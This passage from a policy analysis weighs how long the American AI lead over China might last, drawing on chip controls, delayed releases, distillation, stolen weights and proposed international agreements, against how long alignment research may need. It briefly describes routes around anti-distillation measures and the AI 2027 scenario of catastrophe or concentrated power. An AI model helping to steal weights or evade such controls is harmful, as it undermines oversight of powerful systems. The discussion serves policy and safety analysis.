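American policy is also reducing China's supply of computing power. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from data centres abroad and a fifth from smuggled chips. By the same calculation, losing all the foreign data centres would set China back by just over a month. Losing both would set it back by nearly three months, which would make up for most of the halving.

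Losing access to foreign data centres may hurt some Chinese companies more than others. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Larger companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiles of chips. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

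American companies would also lose more than Chinese companies from a limit on using AI to automate AI research, because they have better models and more chips to run them on. But Chinese companies could catch up sooner than the lead in months suggests, because that estimate is based on them progressing at about the speed they have so far. If automation tripled that speed while American companies made no progress, a nine-month lead would disappear in three months.

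### Holding models back before release

American companies could instead develop models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. This would not slow the growth of capabilities, but it might preserve the lead, because Chinese companies can't distil a model until they have access to it.

In ChinaTalk's example, China gains about six months from drafting, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Suppose American companies start seven months ahead in released models and nine months ahead in their best internal ones. The result depends on how much the lack of new models slows China down.

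| Effect of the delay on Chinese progress | American lead in released models (months) | American lead in internal models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| China loses 3 months | 4 | 12 |
| China loses 6 months | 7 | 15 |

In the last row, customers would see the same gap as before, while the gap between the best models in each country would have grown by six months. That scenario is probably too favourable to the United States, because China would have to lose nearly all the 6.5 months it gains from distillation, even though it could still learn from older American models. In the first row, Chinese products would be almost as good as American ones, and some customers might switch. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to their Chinese rivals.

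The benefit would also be smaller if American companies had already stopped distillation by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around these measures. Resellers already give people in China access to Claude through other countries. Rivals can also train on a model's actions when it edits files or runs tests on a customer's own computer, because those actions remain visible. China appears to have benefited most from American models in coding, which matters especially for safety because a model that codes well can help build its successor.

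Delaying a model's release gives a company more time to test it before the public can use it, but doesn't delay its use by the company's own researchers. The company could use the model to build the next one during testing. The delay would then reduce the risk from customers without giving alignment research more time to keep up.

### Stolen weights

Everything so far assumes that Chinese companies have to train their own models. If someone stole the weights of the best American model, a nine-month lead would disappear immediately, and the thief would have access to abilities that no customer had seen.

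The United States would keep its computing advantage even if China stole an American model. With far fewer chips, China could run fewer copies of the model and would probably take longer to build a better one, so the American lead could grow again if the United States prevented another theft. But if the stolen model was already capable enough to do great harm, regaining the lead later might not help.

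A slowdown could make theft more or less likely. If the chance of theft were 3% a month (an invented figure), it would be 24% over nine months and 52% over two years. Storing a dangerous model for two years would therefore require much better security than storing it for nine months, but the longer slowdown would also give engineers more time to improve security.

Most public information about this security comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, which shows that it is working on the problem but also how many openings there were. The number doesn't show whether the weights would be safe from a determined government. Estimates of how long the American lead would last therefore assume that no one succeeds in stealing the weights.

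### The case for an international agreement

The AI Futures Project thinks even the full lead would be far too short, so Lifland argued in December 2026 for an agreement with China. He and his colleagues don't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

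The group's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The second ending shows why the group is not satisfied with a careful company winning the race. Even if that company aligned its AI, a few people could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences.

The AI Futures Project recommends an alternative, Plan A, that deliberately gives up the American lead. It wants all AI research to be public, so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the frontier and governments can see what each company is doing. It also wants the United States and China to be able to destroy each other's computing power, which would give both a reason to keep the agreement.

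ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new models while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined. Developers then raise capabilities gradually, but only to the level of top human experts, and hold them there from 2035 to 2039 while alignment research matures. From 2040 they move on to superintelligence. AI does about 85% of all work by 2035, so the slowdown would still transform the economy.

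Plan B applies if China refuses. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Plan B therefore tries to make the most of the American lead, which Plan A would make unnecessary.

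Lifland would also accept a stricter agreement, which he calls Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. Their main limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run:

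| Size of training run (calculations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No restriction |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows, and Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

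Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips, which are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. If they became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the upper limit would achieve as much as a run 32 times larger does today. That larger run would use about half the computing power that Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-5. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. This is much harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because a researcher needs far less equipment than a company training a model. They suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers, among other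 checks.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They expect the two governments could bring in nearly every other country, but admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Semafor's *View* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

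### How much time alignment needs

ChinaTalk and the AI Futures Project disagree much less about the size of the lead than their conclusions suggest. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated three to six months, and ChinaTalk estimates six to seven. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement and probably stay ahead. Lifland argues that staying ahead would not leave enough time for alignment, which could be true even if ChinaTalk is right.

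The lead might give American companies somewhat more time than its length suggests. If they stopped completely, Chinese companies would need about nine months at their present speed to match today's best internal American models. But Chinese companies would probably slow down without new American models to learn from. With no help at all from American work, they might need about 15 months. The table compares both figures with different amounts of extra time for safety.

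| Extra time needed | Shortfall with 9 months available | Shortfall with 15 months available |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None |
| 1 year | 3 months | None |
| 2 years | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 years | 9 years 3 months | 8 years 9 months |

For someone who wants to gain a year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for, the answer could depend on whether drafting matters as much as ChinaTalk says. It makes almost no difference to someone who thinks alignment needs a decade.

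No experiment has measured how long alignment will take. Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Lifland wants the risk to be very small and researchers to be highly confident of that, while someone who only wanted to reduce the risk could find nine months well worth having. Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A with Lifland, expects shorter delays to reduce the risk too, though by less than an international agreement would. AI could also do years of research in much less time. In the earlier debate over automated alignment research, one researcher's estimates ranged from three weeks to almost three years, depending on the assumptions. That range is wider than any in the disputes about China's position.

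Some people want to extend the American lead before deciding whether to use it to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the lead to buy time and gain influence in negotiations, while developing technology to verify an agreement. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. According to Noahpinion, China would be more willing to cooperate if the United States were comfortably ahead. Lifland instead hopes that an early pause would persuade China to cooperate.

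But waiting for a larger lead can become a reason never to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China makes people overreact to any sign that it is catching up. To answer her question, they would first need to estimate how much time alignment needs. If alignment needs a year, another six months of lead could be enough. If it needs ten years, even doubling the lead to 18 months would leave the United States eight and a half years short, and the lead would be useful mainly for getting China to agree to a slowdown.
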